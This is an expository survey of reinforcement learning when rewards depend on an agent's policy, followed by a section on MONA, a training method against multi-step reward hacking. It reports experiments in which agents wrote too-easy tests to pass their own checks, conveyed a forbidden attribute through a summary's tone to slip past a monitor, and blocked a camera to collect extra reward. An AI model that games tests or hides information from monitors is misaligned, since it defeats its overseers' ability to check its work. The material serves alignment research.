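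A better commitment would be to wait for the 15 but take the 10 if news arrives that the 15 has fallen through. On day 0 this is worth 2.5 × (1 − q) more than remaining free, so it is better whenever the 15 has any chance of arriving. It works only for events that the agent can describe in advance. Someone other than the agent must also check whether the exception applies, because on day 1 the agent would claim that it does even if it did not.

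## Rewards that depend on the policy and not only on the action

An agent whose preferences never change can also gain by binding itself, if others respond to how it tends to act. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car that chooses at random each day between a careful and an aggressive style. Other drivers do not know which style it is using, so they treat it the same on both kinds of day. If careful driving prevents many accidents and adds little to journey times, comparing the two kinds of day favours careful driving.

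But suppose a company then sells many cars that always drive carefully. Other drivers learn that these cars rarely take risks and start cutting in front of them. Journeys take much longer, and some of the safety benefit disappears. The trial measured the effect of driving carefully on a particular day, but not the effect of having a reputation for it.

Bell and colleagues call their model of such situations a Newcomblike decision process. It is a Markov decision process in which the rewards and the chances of moving between states can depend directly on the agent's policy as well as on its state and action.

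### A small Newcomb problem

The name comes from a puzzle by the physicist William Newcomb, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent can take a closed box alone, or take both it and an open box that visibly holds a small prize. Someone has already predicted the agent's choice and put a large prize in the closed box only if they expected the agent to take only that box.

Suppose the open box holds 1 and the agent takes only the closed box with probability p. The predictor knows p, but not how the agent's random choice will turn out this time, and puts 10 in the closed box with probability p. The average rewards are:

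- closed box only: 10p
- both boxes: 10p + 1
- the policy as a whole: p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 1) = 1 + 9p

| p | Closed box only | Both boxes | Whole policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 11 | 10 |

Taking both boxes earns 1 more in every row, yet the best policy is p = 1, which never does so.

A learner that estimates a value for each action can easily miss this. Many such learners use a softmax rule, which gives actions with higher estimated values a higher probability. A setting called the temperature controls how much randomness remains. If the estimates keep up with the policy, they differ by 1 and the rule gives

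p = 1/(1 + e^(1/temperature))

p is about 0.27 at a temperature of 1, 0.12 at 0.5 and 0.02 at 0.25. Designers usually lower the temperature as learning proceeds, so p falls towards 0 and the reward rises towards 1.

A longer horizon does not help, because the problem has only one step and no later rewards. Even if the agent plays repeatedly with the same policy, the later rewards add the same amount to the value of both actions. At p = 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, taking only the closed box is worth 100 and taking both boxes is worth 101. At a discount factor of 0.99, the values are 1,000 and 1,001.

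### Ratifiable policies

A policy is ratifiable if every action it might take is a best action, given that policy. Richard Jeffrey introduced the idea, and Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, informally describes a ratifiable act as one that is "optimal if chosen". In the small Newcomb problem, only p = 0 is ratifiable, because any other policy sometimes takes the closed box alone, which always earns 1 less than taking both.

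Bell and colleagues prove that if a value-based learner meets two conditions, any policy it converges to is ratifiable. First, its probability of choosing an action whose estimated value is the highest or very close to the highest must approach 1. Second, if its policy converges, its estimates must approach the true action values under the policy it converges to.

To see why, suppose the learner settled at p = 0.7. Its estimates would approach 7 for the closed box and 8 for both. Once the estimates were accurate enough to show the difference, the learner would almost always take both boxes, so p could not stay at 0.7. The same argument rules out p = 1, as long as the learner still occasionally takes both boxes.

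If the learner stops trying some actions, the argument no longer applies, because its estimates need to be accurate only for the actions it still takes. It could go on taking only the closed box and earn 10 every time, never finding out that taking both boxes would have given it 11. Exploration can therefore lead the learner away from the best policy here, although it usually helps a learner find better actions.

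A ratifiable policy can be good or bad. Suppose two players follow the same policy, and each gets a reward of 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and 0 otherwise. Always choosing A and always choosing B are both ratifiable, although always choosing B gives half the reward. Choosing A with probability 1/3 and B otherwise is also ratifiable, and gives an average reward of only 2/3.

Bell and colleagues also prove that a ratifiable policy always exists if rewards and transition probabilities change continuously with the policy. They map each policy to the set of policies that use only the best actions given that policy. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem implies that some policy belongs to its own set, which makes it ratifiable. They think continuity is realistic because a predictor often has to estimate a policy from samples of behaviour, and such estimates change gradually.

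### Learning that never settles

A learner may fail to reach a ratifiable policy even when one exists. In the Death in Damascus puzzle, a person can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Death has already gone to one of the two cities, and the probability d that he chose Damascus equals the probability that the person's policy stays there. The reward is 10 for avoiding Death and 0 for meeting him, so staying earns 10(1 − d) on average and fleeing earns 10d. These are equal only at d = 1/2, so staying with probability 1/2 is the only ratifiable policy. It is also the best policy, with an average reward of 5.

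An ε-greedy learner usually chooses the action with the higher estimated value and occasionally tries the other. If it usually stays in Damascus, it learns that Aleppo is better and switches. Damascus then becomes the better choice, and the learner eventually switches back. It can never settle at d = 1/2, because it always strongly favours one city. If it chooses its favoured city 95 per cent of the time, its average reward is only 0.95.

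Softmax learners can mix their actions more evenly. In simulations by Bell and colleagues, they usually converged in a similar problem if their temperature fell slowly enough. But the researchers also constructed a three-action problem whose only ratifiable policy chooses each action equally often. A softmax learner near that policy tends to move away from it, and the researchers prove that such a learner almost surely never converges.

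Failing to settle on one action is sometimes an advantage. Suppose an ε-greedy learner in the small Newcomb problem usually takes only the closed box, and compares the average past rewards of the two actions. It gets about 10 from the closed box and 11 when it experiments with both, so it eventually switches to both. The predictor then leaves the closed box empty, and the learner gets 1. Nine rewards of 11 and one of 1 average 10, so a single reward of 1 offsets the gains from nine successful experiments. The learner soon goes back to the closed box. It keeps switching in this way and earns nearly 10 on average.

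The result depends on the learner's initial policy. A learner that initially favours taking both boxes gets 1 when it does so and nothing when it tries taking only the closed box, so it has no reason to change. The theorem implies that a value-based learner ends up with 1 if its policy settles while it keeps exploring, but not that every value-based learner does.

### Crediting actions or whole policies

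If the closed box is full with probability b, a policy earns 10b + 1 − p. A learner that credits single actions in effect treats b as fixed, so the slope of the reward in p appears to be −1. But the predictor sets b equal to p, which adds 10 to the slope and makes it +9.

A learner can discover the true slope by comparing whole policies. If it plays for a long time with p = 0.49 and then with p = 0.51, it earns averages of 5.41 and 5.59, a difference of 0.18 for a change of 0.02 in p. This works only if the predictor knows which policy the learner is using each time. The car's daily trial did not meet this condition, because other drivers could not tell which style the car was using.

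Such comparisons can take many plays. Because chance affects whether the closed box is full, the learner would need about 14,000 plays with each of these two policies for the difference to reach three standard errors. Comparing p = 0 with p = 1 takes only one play of each, since the rewards are then always 1 and 10, but a designer may not want to try extreme policies on real roads.

Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the slope in larger problems by comparing nearby policies. Their agent also receives a bonus for acting randomly. If this bonus is large enough and the environment changes smoothly with the policy, they prove that the method needs only a polynomial amount of computation to find the best policy for the reward and bonus together. That policy may differ from the best one for the reward alone.

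Basu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Policy Gradient*, instead calculate the missing part of the slope. Their formula adds terms for the policy's effects on rewards and transitions to the usual policy gradient. In the small Newcomb problem, this gives a slope of −1 + 10 = +9. In a grid-world experiment, their method reached an average return of about 18, while an earlier method that repeatedly retrained the agent stayed near 0. Their method needs a model of how the environment responds to the policy, which a designer may not have.

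The earlier method looks for a stable policy, which *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) defines as one that is best for the environment it brings about. Stability is closely related to ratifiability, and a stable policy can be just as poor as a ratifiable one. For example, a designer who starts with p = 1 finds the closed box always full, and the best policy for a full box is to take both. After the agent is retrained to do so, the box is empty and taking both is still best, so the agent has reached a stable policy with a tenth of its original reward.

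In *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal (2026) shows that stability is easier to reach when agents draw a policy at random from a mixture before each episode. A weak form of stability, which weights possible improvements in each state by how often the agent visits it, is then achievable no matter how abruptly the environment responds. A stronger form, which compares the mixture with every other policy, is not always achievable. In the small Newcomb problem, however, the only stable mixture under either definition is always taking both boxes.

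### Can the dependence go into the state?

A better description of the state would make these problems ordinary if the predictor relies on the agent's record. Suppose the probability that the closed box is full equals the share of the agent's last ten choices in which it took only that box. Leaving the open box lowers the current reward by 1 and raises each of the next ten expected rewards by 1. An agent that can see its record and has a discount factor above about 1/2 should take only the closed box, except near a known end. A longer horizon helps here, as it does in the Harvard game or against an opponent that reacts to past moves.

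The problem also becomes ordinary if the predictor foresees the action itself. If the predictor is 90 per cent accurate, taking only the closed box earns 9 on average and taking both boxes earns 2, so a learner that assigns credit to single actions will choose correctly. Bell and colleagues note that most versions of Newcomb's problem are of this kind. This may explain why *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) reports that unmodified learning algorithms found the solution with the highest expected utility.

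But a predictor might read a program's code or run a copy of it. Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, in *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, study environments that simulate the agent and respond to what it would do in hypothetical situations. The agent's record may not contain that information. A designer could still make the problem ordinary by treating the choice of p as the action, with a reward of 1 + 9p. The learner would then choose among whole policies, like the previous section's precommitted agent, but its commitment would influence a predictor instead of a later self.

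### How common are such problems?

Philosophers disagree about how often Newcomb's problem arises in real life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* says there are many realistic versions, including a prisoner's dilemma between two people who think so alike that each person's choice is evidence of the other's. According to the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, Arif Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality* rejects most proposed examples and accepts only versions of the prisoner's dilemma.

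A learning agent's rewards depend on its policy if others respond to its general behaviour. Bell and colleagues expect this to be common when AI systems deal with people or with one another, and cite reports of human drivers bullying cautious self-driving cars. They also mention people who avoid watching a cat video because they know they would then be recommended many more. However, they think most real environments only partly depend directly on the policy, since most of what happens around a car, for example, is a response to what it actually does.

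Even a weak response to the policy can change which policy is best, if the closed box's prize is large enough relative to the open box's. Suppose the predictor reads the policy with accuracy α, so that the closed box is full with probability αp + (1 − α)(1 − p). The policy's reward then has a slope of 20α − 11 in p, and leaving the open box is better if α is above 0.55. With the prizes in the original puzzle, $1,000 and $1,000,000, the threshold is only 0.5005. Below the threshold, taking both boxes is both the better action and the best policy, so a learner that credits single actions loses no reward by doing so.

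*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on this version with prizes of 1 and 10. The agent calculated the expected reward of many candidate policies and chose the one with the highest. It switched from taking both boxes to taking one when the predictor's accuracy reached 0.55, as expected. But the agent knew the prizes and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so the experiment tested how it chose a policy, not whether it could learn one.

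### The case for taking both boxes

Causal decision theorists judge an act by what it causes, and many deny that the value-based learner makes a mistake. When the agent chooses, the closed box is already full or empty and the choice cannot change that, so taking both boxes gives the agent 1 more in either case.

The usual reply is that people who take one box in Newcomb problems end up richer. Causal decision theorists answer that these problems reward irrational people (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Greene (2018) also argues in *Success-First Decision Theories* that this success does not vindicate evidential decision theory (which judges an act by what it indicates about the world), because the success does not generalise to other problems.

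The two sides disagree much less about what to do before the prediction. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz, who thinks taking both boxes is clearly right, calls it uncontroversial that an agent should commit to taking one if it can do so in time. The commitment changes what the predictor puts in the box, so it is worthwhile on causal grounds too. A causal decision theorist can therefore recommend becoming the kind of agent that takes one box and still think the act of taking one box is irrational.

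A designer who chooses a policy before the predictor examines it is in this earlier position, and should choose p = 1 on either view. The designer must also prevent later learning from undoing the choice, because the agent can get 11 instead of 10 by departing from the policy once, as long as the predictor does not foresee it. With the machine in the first section, an agent following the best policy had no reason to depart from it.

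## Short-horizon training against multi-step reward hacking

Reward misspecification is a gap between the reward used in training and what the designers want. Reward hacking is earning a high reward through behaviour the designers do not want. Short horizons help mainly when data are scarce, because more data can correct a mistaken model of the environment. But more data do not correct a misspecified reward.

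A long horizon can make a wrong reward more harmful. A myopic agent exploits a flaw in the reward only if a single action is enough to gain from it immediately. A farsighted agent can also learn early actions that earn little themselves but make an undeserved reward possible later. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) call this multi-step reward hacking, in which at least two of the steps are each necessary for the high return.

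Designers usually deal with reward hacking by noticing the bad behaviour and changing the reward. Hacks that take several steps are harder to notice because an early step can weaken the checks on later ones, or lead to a situation that the overseer (whoever or whatever supplies the reward) does not understand.

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), which trains the agent to maximise only the immediate reward for each step. That reward includes the overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later. The method does not require the overseer to notice the hack.

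### The two objectives

When the agent chooses its first action, the two kinds of training push it to maximise different quantities:

- **Ordinary training:** r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …
- **MONA:** r₀ + A₀

A₀ is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the first action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. At the next step, the MONA agent maximises r₁ + A₁, and none of that reward is credited to the first action. In practice, the designer lets the agent complete whole episodes, cuts them into single steps, adds the approval to each step's reward and applies a standard learning algorithm.

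MONA sets the discount factor to 0 and relies on an overseer's approval to account for later consequences. Reshaped rewards helped people to plan in a similar way, but the designer calculated the added term from the true later rewards. In MONA, that term must come from the overseer's judgement.

Suppose an agent first writes tests for a computer program and then writes the program. The overseer scores the tests, and the program's reward is the share of the agent's own tests that it passes. The agent can write thorough tests or tests that are correct but too easy:

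| Tests | Overseer's score for the tests | Share of tests the program passes | Total reward | Programs that really work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 60% |
| Too easy | 0.7 | 1 | 1.7 | 20% |

Ordinary training favours the easy tests at any discount factor above 1/2, because they lose 0.2 at the first step and gain 0.4 at the second. Under MONA, the agent compares only 0.9 with 0.7 at the first step, so it writes thorough tests. At the second step it tries to pass as many of them as it can. It earns a lower total reward than the ordinarily trained agent but produces three times as many working programs.

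The overseer in this example only needs to rate easy tests slightly lower than thorough ones, and does not need to know that easy tests lead to bad programs. If both kinds of test scored 0.8, MONA would not favour either, and the result would depend on which kind the agent tended to write before training.

### Tests, loan decisions and a camera

Farquhar and colleagues built a larger version of this example with the 2024 language model Gemini 1.5 Flash. They instructed it to program badly, so that training had something to improve, and then trained it on 649 programming problems. They had a second model score the tests for correctness but did not ask it to judge how much of the problem the tests covered.

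After about 500 training steps, the agent with ordinary training was writing tests that were far too easy and programs that passed them without solving the problem. It scored higher than the MONA agent on its own tests but lower on separate, high-quality tests. The MONA agent improved steadily. This was the pattern across ten training runs with each method.

The comparison somewhat disadvantaged ordinary training, because the score for the tests counted only a tenth as much as that for the program. In the example above, that weighting would lower the threshold discount factor from 0.5 to 0.05. Giving the tests more than twice the weight of the program would make thorough tests the better choice at every discount factor. But to choose that weight, a designer would need to know how much the agent could gain from easy tests, and MONA does not require this information.

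The second experiment was about hidden reasoning. An agent summarised a loan application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, and then used only that summary to accept or reject the application. A monitor penalised any reference to nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, whereas comparing income with expenses predicted it 70 per cent of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so the highest average reward without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

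The MONA agent earned about 0.4. The agent with ordinary training earned more, although the monitor found almost nothing to penalise in either agent's summaries. Farquhar and colleagues then changed only the stated nationality in each application. The ordinary agent's performance fell sharply, while the MONA agent's did not change. The ordinary agent had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries.

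It is less clear that the monitor caused the agent to hide the information. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward, and the ordinary agent still conveyed it only indirectly. They suggest that the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before training.

The third experiment used a small grid in which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. The designers want it to push in one box, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. But the reward is 1 for every box, so an agent that first blocks the camera's view can push in a second one. The penalty is 0.01 per step and an episode lasts at most 50 steps, so the reward for the second box exceeds the total penalty for the steps needed to get it.

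The researchers used as the approval the future reward that a well-behaved policy would earn from each position. That policy never pushes in a second box, so blocking the camera does not raise the approval. A MONA agent learned to push in one box. As the researchers let the agent plan over more steps, it began to block the camera, first from the starting positions where this took the fewest steps.

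MONA could also remove the behaviour after an agent had learned it. An agent that started with a policy of always blocking the camera learned the intended behaviour about as quickly as one that started from scratch. This suggests that MONA changes what the agent gains from hacking, rather than only keeping it from discovering the hack.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, uses data released by the original project to give figures for the neural-network version of this experiment. Ordinary training ended with 91.5 per cent reward hacking and 7.7 per cent intended behaviour, while MONA ended with no hacking and 99.9 per cent intended behaviour. These figures confirm the original project's findings but are not an independent replication of its training.

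Heath also replaced the ideal approval with a learned one. One classifier estimated the probability that an action belonged to intended behaviour, another estimated the probability that it belonged to hacking, and the approval was the first probability minus the second. The best agent trained this way never hacked, but it did what the designers intended only 11.9 per cent of the time and otherwise failed at the task. Heath trained it for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so it may not have become capable enough to hack. The agent learned little from the approval in that time, which makes the result weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

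### Why the overseer's ignorance can help

In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Filan (2025) asked Lindner, one of MONA's developers, why the coding agent did not write easy tests anyway, since they would score as well as thorough ones if the overseer checked only correctness. Lindner replied that the model scoring the tests probably preferred more comprehensive ones, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. The researchers had not tried scoring correctness alone. Lindner argued that a human overseer would behave similarly and find ten nearly identical tests odd, even without knowing what they were for.

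MONA's success in this experiment therefore depended partly on the overseer's preferences. Relying on them is reasonable if preparing a hack usually looks strange or takes extra effort, but less so if the preparation looks like good work.

Filan also raised an objection from a 2020 essay by Richard Ngo. An overseer who judges an action by imagining its results can be fooled by what they imagine, much as a reward based on real results can be mistaken. In Ngo's example, an AI is writing a book that will contain propaganda for AI. The overseer reads the first paragraph, imagines a finished book that sells well, and approves. The overseer then approves each step for its contribution to a long plan that they would reject if they understood it.

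In the testing example, suppose the overseer correctly predicts that the program will pass all the easy tests but only 60 per cent of the thorough ones, and adds these predictions to the first step's scores. That step is now worth 1.7 with easy tests and 1.5 with thorough ones. Ordinary training compares these same totals, so the hack returns even though the agent looks only one step ahead.

Filan concluded that the danger comes from an overseer who foresees the high reward but not what is wrong with the way the agent would get it. An overseer who does not foresee the reward has no reason to approve of the preparation, and one who sees how the agent would get it will disapprove. Lindner agreed, and thought such cases would be uncommon when a person thinks a plan through but more likely if the overseer relied on a prediction market. Traders might notice that a plan would earn a high reward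 but have no reason to report that it would do so improperly.

How the overseer arrives at the approval is therefore as important as the agent's horizon. Farquhar and colleagues rank six ways of doing it, roughly from the safest to the least safe:

| Basis of the approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves | Rejects plans that the overseer could not carry out |
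| The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | Depends on the overseer's judgement |
| A stronger predictor, such as a market or research team, does this | The predictor may foresee a hack's reward and not report the hack |
| The overseer finishes the task in a simulator, and the result counts | The agent can nudge the overseer into completing a hack |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator, and the result counts | Rewards any hack that works in the simulator |
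| The agent finishes the task in reality, and the result counts | Is the same as ordinary training |

The researchers tested something close to the fourth method in the loan experiment. A fixed copy of the model read the agent's summary and made the decision, and the reward for that decision was used as the approval for the summary. The agent could no longer coordinate with its own later step, but it soon learned to exploit the fixed model's responses by writing summaries whose tone led that model to take nationality into account.

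Even the first two methods leave the agent with a reason to influence the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent can gain by controlling the current state, reward and approval, but not by controlling later states or rewards. It may therefore learn to make a step look more useful than it is. *Open Problems with Myopia*, a forum essay, points out that the overseer cannot avoid this influence entirely, because judging an action requires information about it. An overseer who never sees the book's propaganda cannot be persuaded by it, but is less able to judge what the book will do.

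### What the agent loses

A MONA agent can outperform its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent does at least as well as the overseer if the approval equals the reward the overseer would go on to earn after the agent's action.

Take the machine from the first section, with a discount factor of 0.9, and an overseer who always uses it hard. A Good machine is worth 12 to this overseer and a Worn one 10. The agent adds the discounted value of the next state to the immediate reward:

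- Good, gentle: 2 + 0.9 × 12 = 12.8
- Good, hard: 3 + 0.9 × 10 = 12
- Worn, gentle: 0 + 0.9 × 12 = 10.8
- Worn, hard: 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10

The agent uses the machine gently in both states, which is the best policy, and earns 20 from a Good machine. An agent that imitated the overseer would earn 12. The overseer uses the machine badly but correctly judges which states are better, and in this problem that is enough for the agent to find the best policy.

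MONA has the same limit as the values of random play in video games. When a good plan needs several moves in a row that the overseer would not make, the agent never learns the first of them. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Training with MONA would probably not have produced its 37th move in the second game, which surprised experts, who understood only later how good it was.

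Filan doubted that this move was the best example. Expert commentators found it unusual but took it seriously once they saw it. Some opening moves that Go programs discovered later are harder cases, because people could see their point only by playing on for about ten moves. Filan suggested training a Go program with approval from a program of good amateur strength, to see how far the student could surpass the teacher. Lindner thought the student might become much better than its overseer, because people can often recognise a good research proposal that they would not have thought of. He did not claim that MONA could match ordinary training with a correct reward.

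The loss is therefore worth accepting only when the reward is unreliable and a hidden hack could do serious harm. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues considered MONA probably unnecessary for the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring first. They also warned against using a monitor's judgements in the reward during ordinary training. An agent that loses reward whenever the monitor catches it may learn to hide its hacks instead of stopping them.

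Approval does not have to be very accurate. When the researchers added random errors to it in the grid experiment, the agent had to plan several steps ahead to do the task well. It still did the task without blocking the camera at a range of horizons, which Lindner recalled as something like 5 to 15 steps, though the range narrowed as the errors grew. Lindner acknowledged that random errors are a mild test. An overseer with a consistent bias towards steps that happen to prepare a hack would be more dangerous than one who is often wrong at random.

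### What counts as a step

MONA does not prevent reward hacks that take only one step. For example, a chatbot can earn approval with a single reply that tells users what they want to hear. In the coding experiment, the agent sometimes wrote a program that merely recognised the test cases, and the researchers discouraged this by penalising long programs. They argue that one-step hacks are easier to detect and correct than multi-step ones because the overseer has less to check.

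The designer can turn a multi-step hack into a single-step one by making the steps longer. If the agent wrote its tests and its program in one step, MONA would reward the total, and easy tests would again earn the higher reward, 1.7 against 1.5. If the steps are very short, the overseer must judge how useful each small action is, and the agent depends more on the overseer's foresight.

Lindner advises choosing the longest step within which the agent could not do catastrophic harm or set up a plan from which people could not recover. For example, an overseer might judge an agent's approach to a research problem after an hour of work, instead of judging the result after a day. The right length depends on the agent's abilities as well as the task, since a more capable agent can do more harm in an hour.

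Another option is to keep steps short but count the rewards from several of them. Unlike a low discount factor, a fixed limit on the number of steps completely removes the direct effect of distant rewards on the agent's choice. When the researchers made the grid's camera harder to block, the agent began to hack only when it planned over more steps. However, a designer would rarely know in advance how many steps a hack requires.

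A longer horizon usually makes an agent more capable, but Farquhar and colleagues give a counterexample. One path gives rewards of 1, −10 and 100, and another gives −1, 10 and −100. An agent that considers only the first reward takes the first path and ends up with 91. An agent that considers the first two compares −9 with 9, takes the second path and ends up with −91. An agent that considers all three takes the first path again. For the same reason, a short horizon does not rule out multi-step reward hacks. If preparing a hack happens to bring a high immediate reward, the agent may prepare it without looking ahead, and then be close enough to the final reward to pursue it.

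### Whether myopic training produces a myopic agent

MONA makes the training signal short-sighted, but the trained agent may still pursue long-term plans. This is partly intended, since the approval rewards steps for being useful later. Farquhar and colleagues compare the agent to language models, which learn to predict one small piece of text at a time but can still write coherent paragraphs. They claim that MONA removes a reason for the agent to learn multi-step hacks, but they don't claim it guarantees that there will be none.

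In a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training, Carlsmith warns that training a model to pursue long-term goals can make it more likely to develop goals that extend beyond the training episode. He argues that this also applies to short episodes if the designer uses them to encourage long-term planning. By that argument, a more farsighted overseer could make the agent more useful and also more likely to acquire long-term goals of its own.

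*IID vs Myopia*, another forum essay, separates two reasons why an agent might ignore later rewards. If nothing carries over between training episodes, an agent gains nothing by planning beyond the current one. It may appear myopic only because its actions cannot affect later episodes. A myopic agent in the stricter sense would ignore later rewards even if it could affect them.

The essay describes an agent's horizon by the weight its decision at step n gives to the reward at step i. A strictly myopic agent gives a weight of 1 when i = n and 0 otherwise. An agent that is myopic about episodes gives a weight of 1 to every reward in the same episode. Even a strictly myopic agent can engage in some manipulation. For example, one rewarded for accurate predictions might choose a self-fulfilling prediction and collect the reward in the same step.

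*Open Problems with Myopia* lists other ways in which an agent that cares only about the present might act as if it cared about the future. Suppose pressing a button gives an agent a reward of 1 now but reduces the reward of the agent in the next episode by 10. A myopic agent should press it. But if the agent believes that its predecessor reasoned the same way, it may expect −9 from pressing (1 from its own press, minus 10 from its predecessor's) and 0 from refraining. It then refrains, for the same kind of reason that some people take only one box in Newcomb's problem.

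Uncertainty about the time can have a similar effect. If pressing the button lowers the reward of every agent after step 1,000 by 10, an agent that does not know the current step should not press it if it thinks there is more than a 10 per cent chance that step 1,000 has passed. An agent could also have learned the goal of not pressing the button and could pursue that goal one step at a time. Knowing that an agent is myopic is therefore of limited use without knowing its goal.

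These examples assume that the agent reasons about its situation in ways that training may not encourage. A commenter on the essay argues that the usual training methods would teach an agent to press the button because they reward single actions. Methods that select whole policies could teach it to refrain. An earlier experiment found this difference in very simple learners.

### Myopic learners that cooperated with their later selves

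Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, had agents play a prisoner's dilemma against their own previous action. The rewards were:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by 1/2 and raises the next one by 1, so it is worthwhile for any discount factor above 1/2. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per step, and one that always defects earns −1/2. The researchers set the discount factor to 0 and tested whether the agents were really myopic, in which case they would defect. Nearly all the agents trained with a standard learning algorithm defected.

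The researchers then added population-based training, a common way of tuning learning algorithms. Several agents learn in parallel. At regular intervals, an outer loop replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and makes small random changes to the learning settings. Each agent still had a discount factor of 0, but many now cooperated more often than they defected.

When the outer loop compared the agents, those that had been cooperating were earning about 0 and those that had been defecting were earning about −1/2, so it favoured the cooperators. It copied agents that happened to behave as if they were giving up immediate reward for the sake of later reward, although no agent was actually doing so. Cooperation was more common with larger populations, which were more likely to include an unusually cooperative agent, and with shorter intervals, which gave the outer loop more chances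 to copy it.

To separate two possible causes, Krueger and colleagues ran one control experiment in which they replaced the outer loop with one that maximised total reward over each interval. The agents then cooperated only when the interval was longer than one step, so a longer horizon in the outer loop was enough to cause the behaviour.

The other control had no outer loop and used Q-learning agents with a discount factor of 0, which took a random action 10 per cent of the time. In three of five runs, the agents kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time. They could not see their previous action, so they credited their current cooperation with the benefit of having cooperated before. The learner that kept returning to the closed box in the small Newcomb problem made the same mistake. An agent can therefore fail to be myopic just because it assigns credit wrongly.

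A remedy the researchers call context swapping worked well in this game. It moves the agents between copies of the environment after every step, so the reward for one agent's cooperation goes to the next agent to arrive. Cooperation fell to nearly the level seen without an outer loop, although it still reached 20 per cent with ten agents and the shortest interval.

In a simulated news service, a program predicted which articles users would click on, and its recommendations changed users' interests and how often they returned. Population-based training made the predictions more accurate but also increased the change in users' interests. Context swapping, which moved the programs between groups of users, did not prevent this increase.

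A designer using MONA could reintroduce long-term incentives in the same way. Suppose the designer trains 20 agents with MONA and keeps the one with the highest total reward. In the testing example, an agent that happens to write easy tests gets 1.7 and the others get 1.5, so the designer would keep an agent that behaves in the way MONA was supposed to prevent. The designer could avoid this by choosing based on the overseer's approval at each step, or on separate tests of the finished programs.

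## Language models and a fixed buying rule in a simulated wholesale business

MONA's training deliberately gives an agent no credit for later rewards. A company that lets a language model do its buying needs the model to consider them, because today's orders affect next month's sales. Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026), in *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, tested how well models handle such effects. They built SMB Bench, a simulated wholesaler for which a model buys fruit and vegetables over 90 days, and compared the models with a simple buying formula.

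Each business sells 18 to 20 perishable items to walk-in shoppers and to six regular customers, all restaurants or caterers. The model starts a new conversation at 5 a.m. each day and can learn what happened before only from its own notebook and the business's records. It can make up to 60 tool calls to search the records, compare suppliers' offers, place orders and edit its notes. The simulator then runs the rest of the day by fixed rules.

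The score is the change in the value of the business over the quarter. It deducts closing stock that would expire before anyone bought it, and also future orders lost from customers the model has let down. A model therefore gains nothing by neglecting customers in the last few weeks.

### Three delayed effects

Sales records understate demand when an item sells out, because they include only what shoppers managed to buy. If a shop sells 9 kg of an item on a day when the shelf is empty for 8 of its 16 opening hours, shoppers probably wanted about 9 × 16/8 = 18 kg. A buyer who orders another 9 kg will run out again, and 9 kg will seem to be enough because the new records willLook the same. As in the Harvard game, the buyer's own choices keep the buyer from seeing the evidence that would correct them.

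The business immediately pays compensation of 5 per cent on whatever it fails to deliver. In some quarters, short deliveries also cause a larger loss later, because the customer orders less in the following weeks. In those quarters, three weeks of deliveries that are 10 per cent short reduce that customer's orders by two thirds.

The model can switch on protection for a customer, in which case the simulator buys any missing goods locally at 6 a.m. for about 2.54 times the wholesale price. These emergency purchases use the same cash as wholesale orders, so frequent ones can leave too little to restock properly, which makes further emergencies more likely.

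Protecting a customer by buying stock in an emergency usually loses more money that day than failing to deliver. Suppose an item costs 10 wholesale and sells to a restaurant for 15. Buying it in an emergency costs 25.4, so the sale loses 10.4, while failing to deliver costs 0.75 in compensation. The emergency purchase therefore loses 9.65 more that day. Each later sale from ordinary stock earns 5, so the purchase pays for itself if it saves two such sales.

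### Matched quarters and a rule that never changes

Bansal and colleagues ran each of six businesses under three conditions:

- **Normal:** short deliveries do not affect later orders, and the suppliers stay as reliable as they were.
- **Customer loss:** short deliveries shrink customers' later orders.
- **Supplier shock:** customers react in the same way, and from Day 21 the cheapest supplier delivers late or cancels more often.

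The model's input on the first morning is the same in all three conditions, so the model can learn the difference only from what happens afterwards. The normal quarters show how much a model's behaviour would have changed anyway. The simulator can also replay a run up to any morning and then continue with a different action.

The fixed buying rule estimates demand from the last 14 days of sales, corrected for hours when the shelf was empty. Its order for each item is roughly

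booked customer orders + daily demand × (delivery time in days + 1.5) − stock on hand or on its way

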